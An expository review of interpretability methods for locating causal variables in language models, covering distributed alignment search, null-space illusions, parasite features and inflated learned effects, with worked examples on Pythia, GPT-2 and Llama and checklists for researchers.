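Another proposal is to test every map on new inputs, since a lookup table should fail on entries it doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues did this from the start, and the maps for untrained language models still passed. However, the training and test sentences, though different, shared the same names. When they used different names for training and testing on the 410-million-parameter model, they could no longer align the untrained version, even with complex maps. For the fully trained model, the reversible network still scored 100% and the orthogonal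 map scored reasonably high.

This difference makes sense because a trained model already has a general way of handling names, which the map can use. In a random network, the map must encode which activations happen to make the network prefer "Kristi" to "Juana", and examples with other names, such as Omar and Lena, don't provide that information.

If a map works on new items, that does not necessarily mean it has found something in the network. In the equality experiments, the items were random vectors, so practically every test item was new, yet maps for untrained networks still reached over 80%. Likewise, in the task with three pairs, the wrong algorithm scored close to 100% on new vectors. Here the map had apparently learned a general rule. A reversible network can learn by itself to compare two vectors, provided that the activations still contain them. Testing on new inputs can therefore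 show that a map has memorised its training examples, but it cannot detect a map that has learned to compute the variable itself.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a more demanding kind of generalisation. If a network compares a price with two bounds, we should be able to predict how it will behave when the price is in Turkish lira. They cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others, which used only linear maps and found that locating causal variables helps predict a model's behaviour on such variants. This tests a prediction about the network's ordinary answers, which it produces without the map, so a map that does the task itself has no advantage.

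### Random networks and control tasks

Another check is to fit the same kind of map where it should fail, such as on a random network of the same design. With the usual split of the Pythia data, this baseline would have revealed the problem, because the reversible network scored about 100% both before and after Pythia was trained. When the training and test data use separate names, the baseline score drops, which makes the trained model's score more impressive.

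Subtracting the random network's score from the trained network's can mislead, though. The smallest Pythia models aligned less well after training than before it, so the difference would be negative. A random network may preserve its input in a more accessible form than a trained one, which has learned to treat many inputs alike. The random network's score therefore doesn't always show how much of the trained network's score comes from the map alone.

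Control tasks keep the trained network and change the target. For probes, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to give the inputs arbitrary labels and measure how well the probe learns them. A probe that learns arbitrary labels easily deserves less credit for learning the real ones. Arora and others applied the idea to causal abstraction in 2024. But learning arbitrary labels is mainly a test of memorisation, and the maps for the equality task may have learned a genuine rule. A rival algorithm that the network is known not to use is a harder control. Researchers have such a rival only for networks that they trained to follow a particular algorithm, but they could use those networks to find out which maps are too powerful before applying the maps elsewhere.

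### Accuracy against complexity

We could also report the IIA for a range of maps, from simple to complex, rather than look for one right level of complexity. Pimentel and others suggested this for probes in 2020, and Sutter and colleagues in effect did it for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The model begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, the IIA is almost 100% at every stage of training. A four-layer network does nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Networks with one or two layers reach that level only later in training, and orthogonal maps come close only at the end.

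The curve contains information that no single score does. Training clearly made the order of the names easier to find and manipulate, although the most powerful map could do both throughout. But the curve doesn't show exactly when the model starts to implement the algorithm. Someone who accepts two-layer maps will place that point earlier in training than someone who accepts only linear ones.

The number of layers is also a rough measure of complexity, because it is specific to one design of map and the result depends on how well the training goes. For the smallest untrained Pythia model, the map's loss barely changed for thousands of steps, then dropped suddenly after about 6,000. If the researchers had stopped at 5,000, they would have concluded that this map was too simple. In repeated experiments with five versions of the largest model, they found no alignment for one version that had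 learned the task, and they suspect the problem was in the map's training.

Another idea from the work on probes is to measure the map's description length, which is the number of bits needed to describe the map and correct its errors. The map from the proof would have a long description, because its table has an entry for every swap. But a general rule such as "compare the two vectors" would have a short one, so the measure might not penalise a map that itself computes the variable.

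### Non-linear codes

How much we lose by allowing only linear maps depends on how often networks encode concepts nonlinearly. The clearest example of a nonlinear code comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time. In 2024, Csordás and others trained some of these networks to repeat a sequence of symbols and found what they called onion representations. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, each symbol has its own direction, and the symbol's position in the sequence determines the vector's order of magnitude.

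Suppose, to simplify, that the scales are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The network then stores the sequence "a, b, a" as

1·**a** + 0.1·**b** + 0.01·**a** = 1.01·**a** + 0.1·**b**.

The coefficient of **a** has a 1 in its first and third digits, so "a" is the first and third symbol. All positions share the same directions, so no subspace contains only the second symbol, and a linear swap would move parts of all three. Replacing only the second symbol is like changing one digit of a number, which is a valid but nonlinear intervention. A researcher who used only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store the symbols separately.

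This example doesn't require an unrestricted map, however. Someone who suspects an onion code can write down a map that reads and replaces symbols at particular scales. Such a map would have too few adjustable parameters to hold a lookup table. Starting from a specific hypothesis about the code therefore avoids much of the dilemma, but requires someone to come up with that hypothesis.

For pretrained language models, the evidence is weaker. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged on a circle, numbers on a helix, and syntactic structure that a non-linear probe recovers better than a linear one. But a circle or a helix can lie within a linear subspace of a few dimensions, so a linear swap can still move the whole variable. The syntax result shows only what a probe can decode, not what the model uses. The Othello network is another reason for caution, because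 its encoding only seemed to be non-linear.

Geiger, Harding and Icard write that no pretrained large language model is known to hold a causal variable in a non-linear form. *Parasite Features* reports growing evidence that models use representations which "may exceed" the linear hypothesis, and lists several papers from 2025 and 2026. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite at least one of these papers, by Wurgaft and others, but as a case of complex geometry rather than a counterexample. The question is still open. In a convincing counterexample, a swap would work on new kinds of input with a simple non-linear map but fail with every linear subspace of reasonable size. The same non-linear map would also have to fail on an untrained model.

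## Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Restricting alignment maps to linear functions rules out lookup tables, but a linear map can still pass the swap test without finding anything the network uses. It can read a variable from one direction and change the output by writing to another, even if the network never connects the two.

### A network with three hidden neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values and returns x:

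h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron, h₁, varies with the input but does not affect the output, because its outgoing weight is zero. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. The second, h₂, would affect the output if it changed, but it is zero on every input, so they call it dormant. Only h₃ both varies with the input and affects the output.

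With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping h₃ turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Swapping along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, also gives 5. The source and base differ by (4, 0, 4), whose component along v is (2, 2, 0). Adding this component to the base gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The same thing happens for every base and source, so v has an IIA of 100%, even though h₃ still holds the base's value. The swap used h₁ to get the difference between the inputs and put half of it into h₂, whose weight of 2 then doubled that half to give the full difference.

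The objective of distributed alignment search (DAS) does not favor h₃ over v. If x′ is the source, swapping along a unit vector (a, b, c) gives the output x + (a + c)(2b + c)(x′ − x). Infinitely many unit vectors satisfy (a + c)(2b + c) = 1, and all of them score perfectly.

### The same effect in GPT-2

An MLP in a transformer has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a matrix turns their values into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The matrix's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. Activations can vary with the input along these dimensions, but that variation has no effect on anything later in the network.

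Makelov and colleagues looked for the order of the names in indirect object identification. Wang and others had already found that when GPT-2 small does this task, heads in layers 7 and 8 write the position of the repeated name to the residual stream at the last token, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups but contributes little. DAS nevertheless found a direction in its hidden activations that seemed to carry the order of the names.

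To check this direction, the researchers removed the part that lies in the null space, rescaled the rest to unit length and repeated the swap. They did the same with a direction DAS had found in the residual stream after layer 8. Every part of the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they removed the part that does not affect three of the reading heads.

The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one. At 100% the average preference is zero, and above 100% it favors the repeated name.

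| Site | Direction found by DAS | Without the ignored part |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that later layers can't read, and swapping the MLP's entire activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. Makelov and colleagues could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. Finding such a direction is therefore not evidence that the MLP has learned anything about names.

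They expect to find one in almost any MLP that lies between a component that writes a variable to the residual stream and another that reads it. The MLP receives the variable as part of its input, so its hidden activations vary with the variable's value, even within the null space. Its output matrix can also produce any vector in the residual stream, including the one the reading component responds to. DAS only has to add the two directions.

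The effect also appeared when a larger version of GPT-2 recalled facts. Swapping along a single direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but this no longer worked when the researchers removed the direction's null-space part. This may explain why model editing, which overwrites a fact by making a small change to an MLP's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such edits are closely related to swaps along one direction, so an edit could succeed by activating a dormant pathway.

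### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the null-space test to h₃, which everyone agrees is a genuine cause in the three-neuron network. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of h₃'s direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5. The output moves only 20% of the way from 1 to 5, so the test would reject the true cause.

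However, this figure depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale the vector to unit length, which makes the output 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling makes the apparent illusion larger, but working through the swap gives the opposite result. Even with rescaling, the test still doesn't work in this network, because the misleading direction v reduces to the same unit vector as h₃ and so passes too.

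The reply argues more generally that the inputs determine the directions in which activations vary, and these needn't match the directions that the next layer reads. A genuine representation can therefore lie partly in a null space. The reply also describes the three-neuron network as computing x − x + x, where v carries the first x, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 carries −x, and h₃ carries the last x. The first two terms cancel in an ordinary run. Changing only the first from 1 to 5 gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5, so on this description v is a real pathway.

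Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice between the two descriptions is arbitrary in their toy network. For GPT-2, they consider cancellation unlikely because it would require two strong, almost perfectly opposed signals in every MLP on the path, even one with random weights. That seems right, but it isn't a proof.

The reply is more convincing about the strength of the GPT-2 evidence. The swap in the MLP changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, on a task where the model is right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components contribute to the prediction, so a direction that removes half of the model's preference matters even if it rarely changes the prediction. But a researcher who relied on IIA would not have reported a variable with a score of 4.2%. The factual recall experiment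 is a better example of the danger, because the swaps in it did change the model's answer.

Wu and colleagues agree that such directions will be common in MLPs and that researchers need to think carefully about the geometry. They thus concede the most important point in practice, which is that a direction can control the output even if the network doesn't use it in ordinary runs. The two sides may hold similar views, since Geiger is an author of both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

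### Parasite features

In the three-neuron example, both directions concern the same variable and one of them has no effect. *Parasite Features* shows that neither condition is necessary. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that chooses "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". We copy the model and add one neuron, whose value is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. Yet if we swap along a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb, the subject's gender will appear to influence whether the verb is singular or plural.

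A parasite feature is a false variable of this kind. It combines two directions that the network doesn't connect:

- A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property. The projection is above a threshold for every input that has the property, and below the negative of that threshold for every input that lacks it.
- A steering direction changes the output. Pushing an activation far enough one way along it produces one behaviour, and pushing it far enough the other way produces the alternative.

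In real models the discriminative direction needn't be inert. It may be useful for some other task.

How easily a map can join the two depends on its type. If we swap a single coordinate under any invertible linear map, the new activation is

h_new = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w.

The map reads the difference between the source and base activations along r and writes it along w. In DAS with one dimension, r and w are the same unit vector. A general linear map only has to satisfy r · w = 1, so it can read along the discriminative direction d and write along d + λs, where s is the steering direction (assumed perpendicular to d) and λ is any number.

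Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers. Sums that carry a one lie within 0.1 of +1 along d, and the others lie within 0.1 of −1. All ordinary sums lie at 0 along s. Pushing an activation above 3 along s raises the answer by 10, and pushing it below −3 lowers it by 10. With λ = 2, a swap from a sum with a carry into a sum without one moves the second sum's activation from about (−1, 0) to (1, 4) in (d, s) coordinates, which raises the answer by 10. The reverse swap lowers it by 10. Two sums that both carry, or both don't, differ by at most 0.2 along d, so a swap between them moves the activation at most 0.4 along s and the answer stays the same. The model passes every test for a stored carry, although s never varies in ordinary addition.

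The paper's main theorem says that such a map exists whenever there is a discriminative direction and a steering direction, the two aren't parallel, and

gap ÷ spread > (m + t) ÷ 2c.

The gap is the smallest distance between any ordinary activation and a steering threshold, and the spread is the largest difference along d between two inputs of the same kind. On the right side, m is the largest distance from zero that ordinary activations reach along s, t is the steering threshold, and c is the discriminative threshold. In the example, the left side is 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 and the right side is (0 + 3) ÷ 1.8, or about 1.7. Any λ between these two values works. A smaller λ might not push the activation over the steering threshold, and a larger one might change the answer when both inputs are of the same kind.

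The proof also requires the network to give the same answers as the algorithm in ordinary runs, although the theorem doesn't list this as a condition. A swap between inputs of the same kind doesn't change the network's answer, so the result is right only if the original answer was right.

Rotations are safer because they read and write along the same direction, so they can't amplify the difference. In the addition example, the direction halfway between d and s would move the activation by only about 1 along s, well short of 3. But a second theorem shows that rotations can also produce parasite features if the two kinds of input lie far enough apart. In the three-neuron network, a rotation was enough to produce one.

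### Making gender control the verb

The experiments in *Parasite Features* use maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the activation, applies an invertible linear transformation to two of the new coordinates, and then swaps one of them. Within the plane of those two coordinates, the directions for reading and writing can differ.

In the first task, the swap should make Pythia-1B follow a deliberately absurd rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". The researchers trained a map on 400 pairs of sentences at the last token of the subject and tested it on 50 new pairs. The map had a strong effect across layers, especially at layer 4, and a stronger effect than a rotation. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap with the more flexible map changed the odds between singular and plural about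 17-fold, compared with 8-fold for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map changed the odds about 12-fold, so ordinary DAS can also link gender to verb number.

Checking the model's ordinary answers is enough to expose this link, because the model normally continues "the woman" with a singular verb. A parasite feature is more dangerous when the algorithm is plausible and the model already gives the right answers.

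### The carried one in Llama

The carry in two-digit addition is such a case, and the benchmark MIB had proposed it as a variable that models might store. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right, but researchers using rotations had failed to find the carry in it. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't, replacing the base's carry value with the source's should change the base's answer to 81. A more flexible map, which adds a linear step to the rotation, could make this change and worked best at layer 20.

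The researchers then trained the same kind of map to make a carry change the answer by 1 instead of 10, then by 2, and so on up to 9. No method of addition uses a carry this way, but the map succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. A map that can make the carry change the answer by 3 would probably succeed with 10 whether or not the model stores a carry at that site, so the high score for 10 is poor evidence that it does.

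They also drew an "intervention landscape". The fitted map works in a plane, so they covered the plane with a grid of points. For each point, they picked a random prompt from the test set, moved its activation to that point, and recorded how the answer changed. They then marked where the activations from ordinary prompts lie.

With a genuine variable, inputs that have a given value should lie in the region that produces the matching output. The landscape for true number agreement in Pythia has this form, with singular subjects in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. In the landscape for the carry, sums with and without a carry separate along one diagonal, but all of them lie in a region where the answer doesn't change. The regions that raise or lower the answer by 10 lie along the other diagonal. Moving a sum without a carry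 to where sums with a carry normally lie therefore doesn't change its answer. The swap works only because it moves the activation to a region where neither kind of sum normally lies. The results for the gender task are similar.

The researchers also removed the plane from the activations at layer 20, and Llama's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials. If the model stored the carry only in this plane, removing the plane should have caused many more errors.

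But networks can compensate for damage, as *Parasite Features* acknowledges. Later components may take over when an earlier one fails, and the model may hold a second copy of the carry elsewhere. The fall to 98.8% is also slightly larger than removing a random plane usually causes, so the plane may play some small part. The test therefore shows that the model doesn't depend on this plane, but not that it never uses it. The other two tests don't have this problem, because they concern how the swap gets its effect. Even together, the three tests can't rule out that Llama stores the carry at another site or in a non-linear form.

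Testing on new examples doesn't protect against parasite features either. In another experiment, the topic of a review controlled whether Llama called it positive or negative. Swapping from a sentence about breakfast into one about a concert made the word "negative" more likely, although both sentences were full of praise. This worked with nouns and adjectives that weren't in the map's training data, and made the target word 37 times as likely relative to the alternative. Both directions the map found generalise to new examples, but the connection between them was false.

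Whether a connection is false is partly a matter of judgement, because the paper requires the two directions to be "causally independent" but defines this only informally. Gender and verb number are clearly unrelated in English, but for the carry, the judgement depends on the landscape and the controls.

### Activations that no input produces

In the three-neuron network, the swap makes h₂ equal to 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study how often interventions create such activations, and when it matters, in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Such activations are hard to avoid. Suppose the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that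 this can happen with nearly any shape except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates. They also measured departures from the natural distribution in three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

A departure is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the rest of the network. In the three-neuron network, the swap along v changes h₁ from 1 to 3 without affecting the output. But changing h₂ from 0 to 2 activates a pathway that is otherwise inactive. Grant and colleagues call such departures pernicious. They stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. A change in a layer's null space is harmless if we claim only that the layer's output stays the same, but it could mislead us about what individual weights contribute.

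In one example, a small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three units is positive. To turn a class B input into an A, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes to its activation. The network's answer changes as intended, but for one input the whole positive sum comes from a unit that is zero on every ordinary A and B input.

The silent unit can also affect the network's output in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, which it chooses when a separate context value is high enough. With their weights, the network assigns ordinary inputs to C only when the context value is above 1.25, but it assigns the altered input to C above 0.75. An experiment that kept the context value below 0.75 would miss this difference.

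To address this, they add a penalty to the DAS loss. For each swap, they find ordinary inputs that already have the values the swap is meant to produce, and average the activations from those inputs. The penalty grows as the swapped activation moves away from this average. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with Alpaca and prices, a small penalty brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA.

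They then trained a small network on artificial activations with ten classes, and compared ordinary DAS with a version trained only on the penalty, which they applied only to the subspaces for the variables. The distance between the swapped and natural distributions was 0.032 with ordinary DAS and 0.007 with the penalty version, and both had an IIA above 99%. The penalty version also worked better on classes that it hadn't seen in training. This is the best evidence that the departures matter, but it comes from a very simple setting. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller departures can still activate hidden pathways.

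The penalty should also discourage some parasite features. In the addition example, it would favour moving the activation to (1, 0), where sums with a carry normally lie, over (1, 4). Neither paper reports trying this. The penalty would help less if the steering direction varied in ordinary use, because the swapped activation could then be close to activations that other inputs often produce.

### Checks for a fitted subspace

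No single test separates genuine variables from joined directions in every case, so a researcher who has found a subspace with a high IIA should run several:

1. Compare the algorithm with the network's answers when nothing is swapped. This rules out the link between gender and verb number, but not the carry.
2. Prefer the residual stream to the inside of an MLP, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. Everything that earlier layers pass on at a token position goes through the residual stream, so the real signal can't take a route around the swap.
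3. For a direction inside an MLP, remove the part that the output matrix ignores, rescale the rest and repeat the swap. A large fall is a reason for suspicion, though the reply shows why it can't settle the matter.
4. Fit the same kind of map at the same site to an absurd rule, such as a carry that changes the answer by 3. If this scores as well as the real hypothesis, the real score means little.
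5. Measure how far the swapped activations are from ordinary ones with the intended values. If the map works in a plane, draw the landscape.
6. Remove the subspace and compare the damage with that from random subspaces of the same size. Repeat this at neighbouring layers in case the network holds copies.
7. Find out which components write to the direction and which read from it. In GPT-2, the heads known to write the order of the names also write to the direction that DAS found in the residual stream. That direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one to which the reading heads' attention is most sensitive, whereas two random directions would typically score about 0.03.

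## Learned subspaces whose effect exceeds that of the whole state

The checks for joined directions don't establish how large a subspace's effect should be. We can compare its effect with that of whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at a site and involves no training. A single direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) often changes the output far more than whole-state patching does, even though the entire activation contains every subspace.

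### The puzzle in CausalGym

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 tasks about English grammar. Each task consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and therefore continue differently. For example, "The author near the senators" continues with "is", and "The authors near the senators" continues with "are". If the first sentence is the base and the second is the source, a successful swap makes the model predict "are". The score is the change in the log odds:

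score = log(p(are) ÷ p(is)) after the swap − log(p(are) ÷ p(is)) before it.

For each method, Arora and colleagues took the score at the best position in every layer and averaged over the layers. In Pythia-1B, DAS scored 10.74, meaning that the odds of the source's answer rose about 46,000-fold. Linear probes came second with 3.66, or about 39-fold. But DAS also did well on a control task in which the two answers were the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". With the control scores subtracted, the probes scored higher than DAS, at 4.24 against 3.34. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of DAS's advantage comes from training on the model's outputs.

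Their appendix also gives scores for whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, divided the DAS scores by the whole-state scores. The median ratio was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of the nine model sizes. In Pythia-31M, for instance, the average score is 5.82 for DAS and 2.44 for the whole state.

They also found that an error in the benchmark's code makes it read the wrong token for some sentences in 19 of the 29 tasks. After they fixed the error and re-ran five model sizes on those tasks, the probes and the difference of means (the average activation for one answer minus that for the other) rose to about the level of whole-state patching. DAS stayed at 1.9 to 3.7 times that level, so the error doesn't explain why DAS has a larger effect than patching the whole state.

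### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the source's activation minus the base's, and let w be the gradient of the log odds, which measures how much they change per unit of change in each coordinate. To first order, meaning that we ignore any curvature, adding a vector v to the base's activation changes the log odds by w · v. Whole-state patching adds Δ, so its effect is w · Δ. A swap along a unit direction d adds only the part of Δ that lies along d, and its effect is

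(w · d)(d · Δ).

If we split Δ into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to w · Δ. One part can therefore have a larger effect than Δ only if the remaining parts together have a negative effect.

Suppose that w = (1, 1) and Δ = (3, −1):

| What is swapped | Change in the activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (3, −1) | 2 |
| The first coordinate | (3, 0) | 3 |
| The second coordinate | (0, −1) | −1 |
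| The best single direction, (0.97, 0.23) | (2.62, 0.62) | 3.24 |
| The direction perpendicular to it | (0.38, −1.62) | −1.24 |

Swapping only the first coordinate has a larger effect than swapping the whole state because swapping the second moves the output back. This could be a sign of success, since swapping only the first would isolate one variable if the two coordinates held different ones. That explanation doesn't work for the best direction. Swapping along it raises the second coordinate by 0.62, although the source's value is lower than the base's, so part of the effect comes from moving the activation away from the source.

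The best direction lies halfway between w and Δ, and its effect is

½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|) = ½(2 + √20) ≈ 3.24.

This is larger than w · Δ unless w and Δ point the same way. In practice, one direction has to work for many pairs. If the gradient points the same way for every pair, the largest average effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times that of the whole state, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the average change. In the example, θ is 63° and the ratio is 1.62. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. At 90°, the whole state has no effect but the best direction still does, which is the form of the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

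When different pairs have different gradient directions, patching a single direction may have less effect than patching the whole state. This happens in indirect object identification with twenty names, where no single direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz found matched the effect of whole-state patching in any model.

### Changing only the objective

The usual DAS loss is cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making that answer more probable than the source input itself would. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such an objective effect-seeking. It is still in use, for example in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026), which trains a single direction with this loss to test whether different grammatical constructions share a mechanism.

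A target-aimed objective is lowest when the swap has a particular effect. The simplest is the squared difference between the effect of the swap and T, the change in the log odds when we replace the whole input. CDAS (Bao and others, 2026) also has a target. It uses the same swap as DAS and minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token distribution after the swap and that of the source run. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, so overshooting the source increases the loss. Probes and the difference of means do not use the effect of the swap.

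Tanyel and Ayvaz first compared the objectives at the readout, the last layer's activation at the last token. The output depends only on this activation, so replacing all of it has an effect of exactly T. They used fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment, facts and names. For each task and model, they trained single directions from the same three random starting points and changed only the loss.

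In 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations of task and model, some direction could have an effect larger than T. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of these, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model. DAS with squared error had effects that differed from T by a median of only 3.0%. CDAS had median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 times T, but individual results ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times T, because matching a whole distribution doesn't determine the odds between two particular answers.

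Nearly all the exceptions were constructions in which the base's answer was "ever", to which the models gave a probability of about 0.005. Making an already improbable word less probable raises the log odds but hardly lowers the cross-entropy, so training did not produce that part of the possible excess.

Several other explanations for the excess failed. Ten times as much training left it about the same, and using up to 64 dimensions didn't remove it. It also appeared on new prompts of the same kind, though it often disappeared on new constructions because no direction could exceed T there. Changes of noun don't explain the excess either. CausalGym's pairs for subject-verb agreement often change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister", and DAS might be right to leave out the change of noun if it pushed the output back. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the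 number, DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases, and by about as much.

Within a model family, the excess tends to grow with model size. The effect of DAS relative to T rose by a median of 29% from the smallest to the largest of three Llama models. The median rise was 18% for Qwen2.5 and 16% for Pythia.

### Inside the network

Whole-state patching has a smaller effect than T at most sites inside a network, because the output also depends on other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the effect of whole-state patching at 18,221 sites in six models with up to 1 billion parameters. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them.

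In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B completes the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The other review in the pair has "vile" and "hated" in place of "sweet" and "cherished". At layer 10, replacing the whole activation at the verb had an effect of 0.09 T, while replacing only its value along the DAS direction had an effect of 0.86 T.

Much of this difference comes from attention. How strongly the last token attends to the verb depends partly on the verb's activation. Swapping only a learned direction can increase this attention even where swapping the whole state barely changes it, so more information from the verb reaches the output. To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the base run. This removed 89% of the DAS effect at the verb. Summed over all sites, it removed 58% of the excess, while whole-state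 patching kept 90% of its effect.

The objectives that had worked well at the readout did much worse here. At 4,630 sites, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with a swap at one other part of the sentence. The table shows how often a learned direction changed the output at these sites anyway:

| Objective | Median effect at the readout | Sites with an effect, of 4,630 |
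|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64–3.00 T | 4,300 |
| Squared error aimed at T | Close to T | 4,354 |
| CDAS | 0.91–1.06 T | 3,720 |

The effects were mostly small, with medians of 0.02 to 0.04 T. But CDAS and the squared error both target the source's final output, and these sites contribute almost nothing to that output. Training therefore rewards any direction that moves the output towards the source's, whether or not the network uses that site.

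When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction with a squared-error loss whose target was the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, the learned effect was close to that target. This is expected, since the direction was trained to have that effect, but it shows that the size of a learned effect depends on the target the researcher chose. The size is therefore poor evidence of what the network does by itself.

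One objection is that a site might carry two variables whose effects cancel, so whole-state patching would show no effect even though the network uses both. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect. That is true, but the net effect measures how much the site contributes for these inputs, not whether it holds a variable. The pairs that change only the subject's number are a better answer, though they cover only agreement and can't separate number from other features of the plural form.

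The mathematics is reliable, because Tanyel and Ayvaz checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Inside the network, however, the first-order theory is only approximate, and DAS exceeded the theory's predicted maximum at 4,894 sites. The comparisons with whole-state patching don't depend on the theory, since both effects were measured by running the network. The paper lists no journal or conference that has reviewed it, and no other group appears to have replicated the experiments. The experiments cover only base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. For models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the measurements inside the network cover only three tasks.

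### How accuracy hides the excess

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) doesn't measure how far a swap moves the output. Suppose the log odds of the source's answer are −4 on the base and +4 on the source, so T is 8. Swapping the whole state at the readout raises the log odds to +4, while swapping along a direction with an effect of 3 T raises them to +20. IIA counts each swap as one success.

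IIA can reveal the excess only on pairs where whole-state patching fails. DAS exceeded T at the readout in 1,103 cases. In 317 of them, both methods got every test pair right. In another 555, DAS was significantly more accurate. A researcher who saw only these accuracies might conclude that DAS had isolated the variable better.

Choosing the training objective with the highest IIA also favours the inflated effects. At the readout, the median IIA per model was 96–100% for subspaces trained with cross-entropy, 93–97% for swapping the whole state, and 86–94% for subspaces trained with squared error.

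### A check to report with every learned effect

Control tasks and random networks can show that a method is too flexible, but not how much the trained network itself does at a particular site. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore propose a comparison at the site where the researcher found the learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching there, with a confidence interval. Do this for the site alone, and also measure how much the site adds when swapped together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer. Use whichever is larger on the training pairs. At the readout, the answer is T.
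2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference is not significantly above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five runs with a swap for each test pair, once the researcher has chosen the other part of the sentence. For the film review, it gives the following results, with effects as multiples of T:

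| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | Removed by fixing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | – | 88% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

The check changes how we read one of CausalGym's results. After "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the next word can be "any", but if "The" replaces "No", it should be "some". Arora and colleagues inferred from the DAS scores in Pythia-1B that the model moves the negation from "No" to "that", then to "has" and then to the main verb. Whole-state patching confirms this path. But DAS also has an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 T at "No" in layers 6 to 8, where patching the whole state has an effect of at most 0.06 T because the model has already passed the information on.

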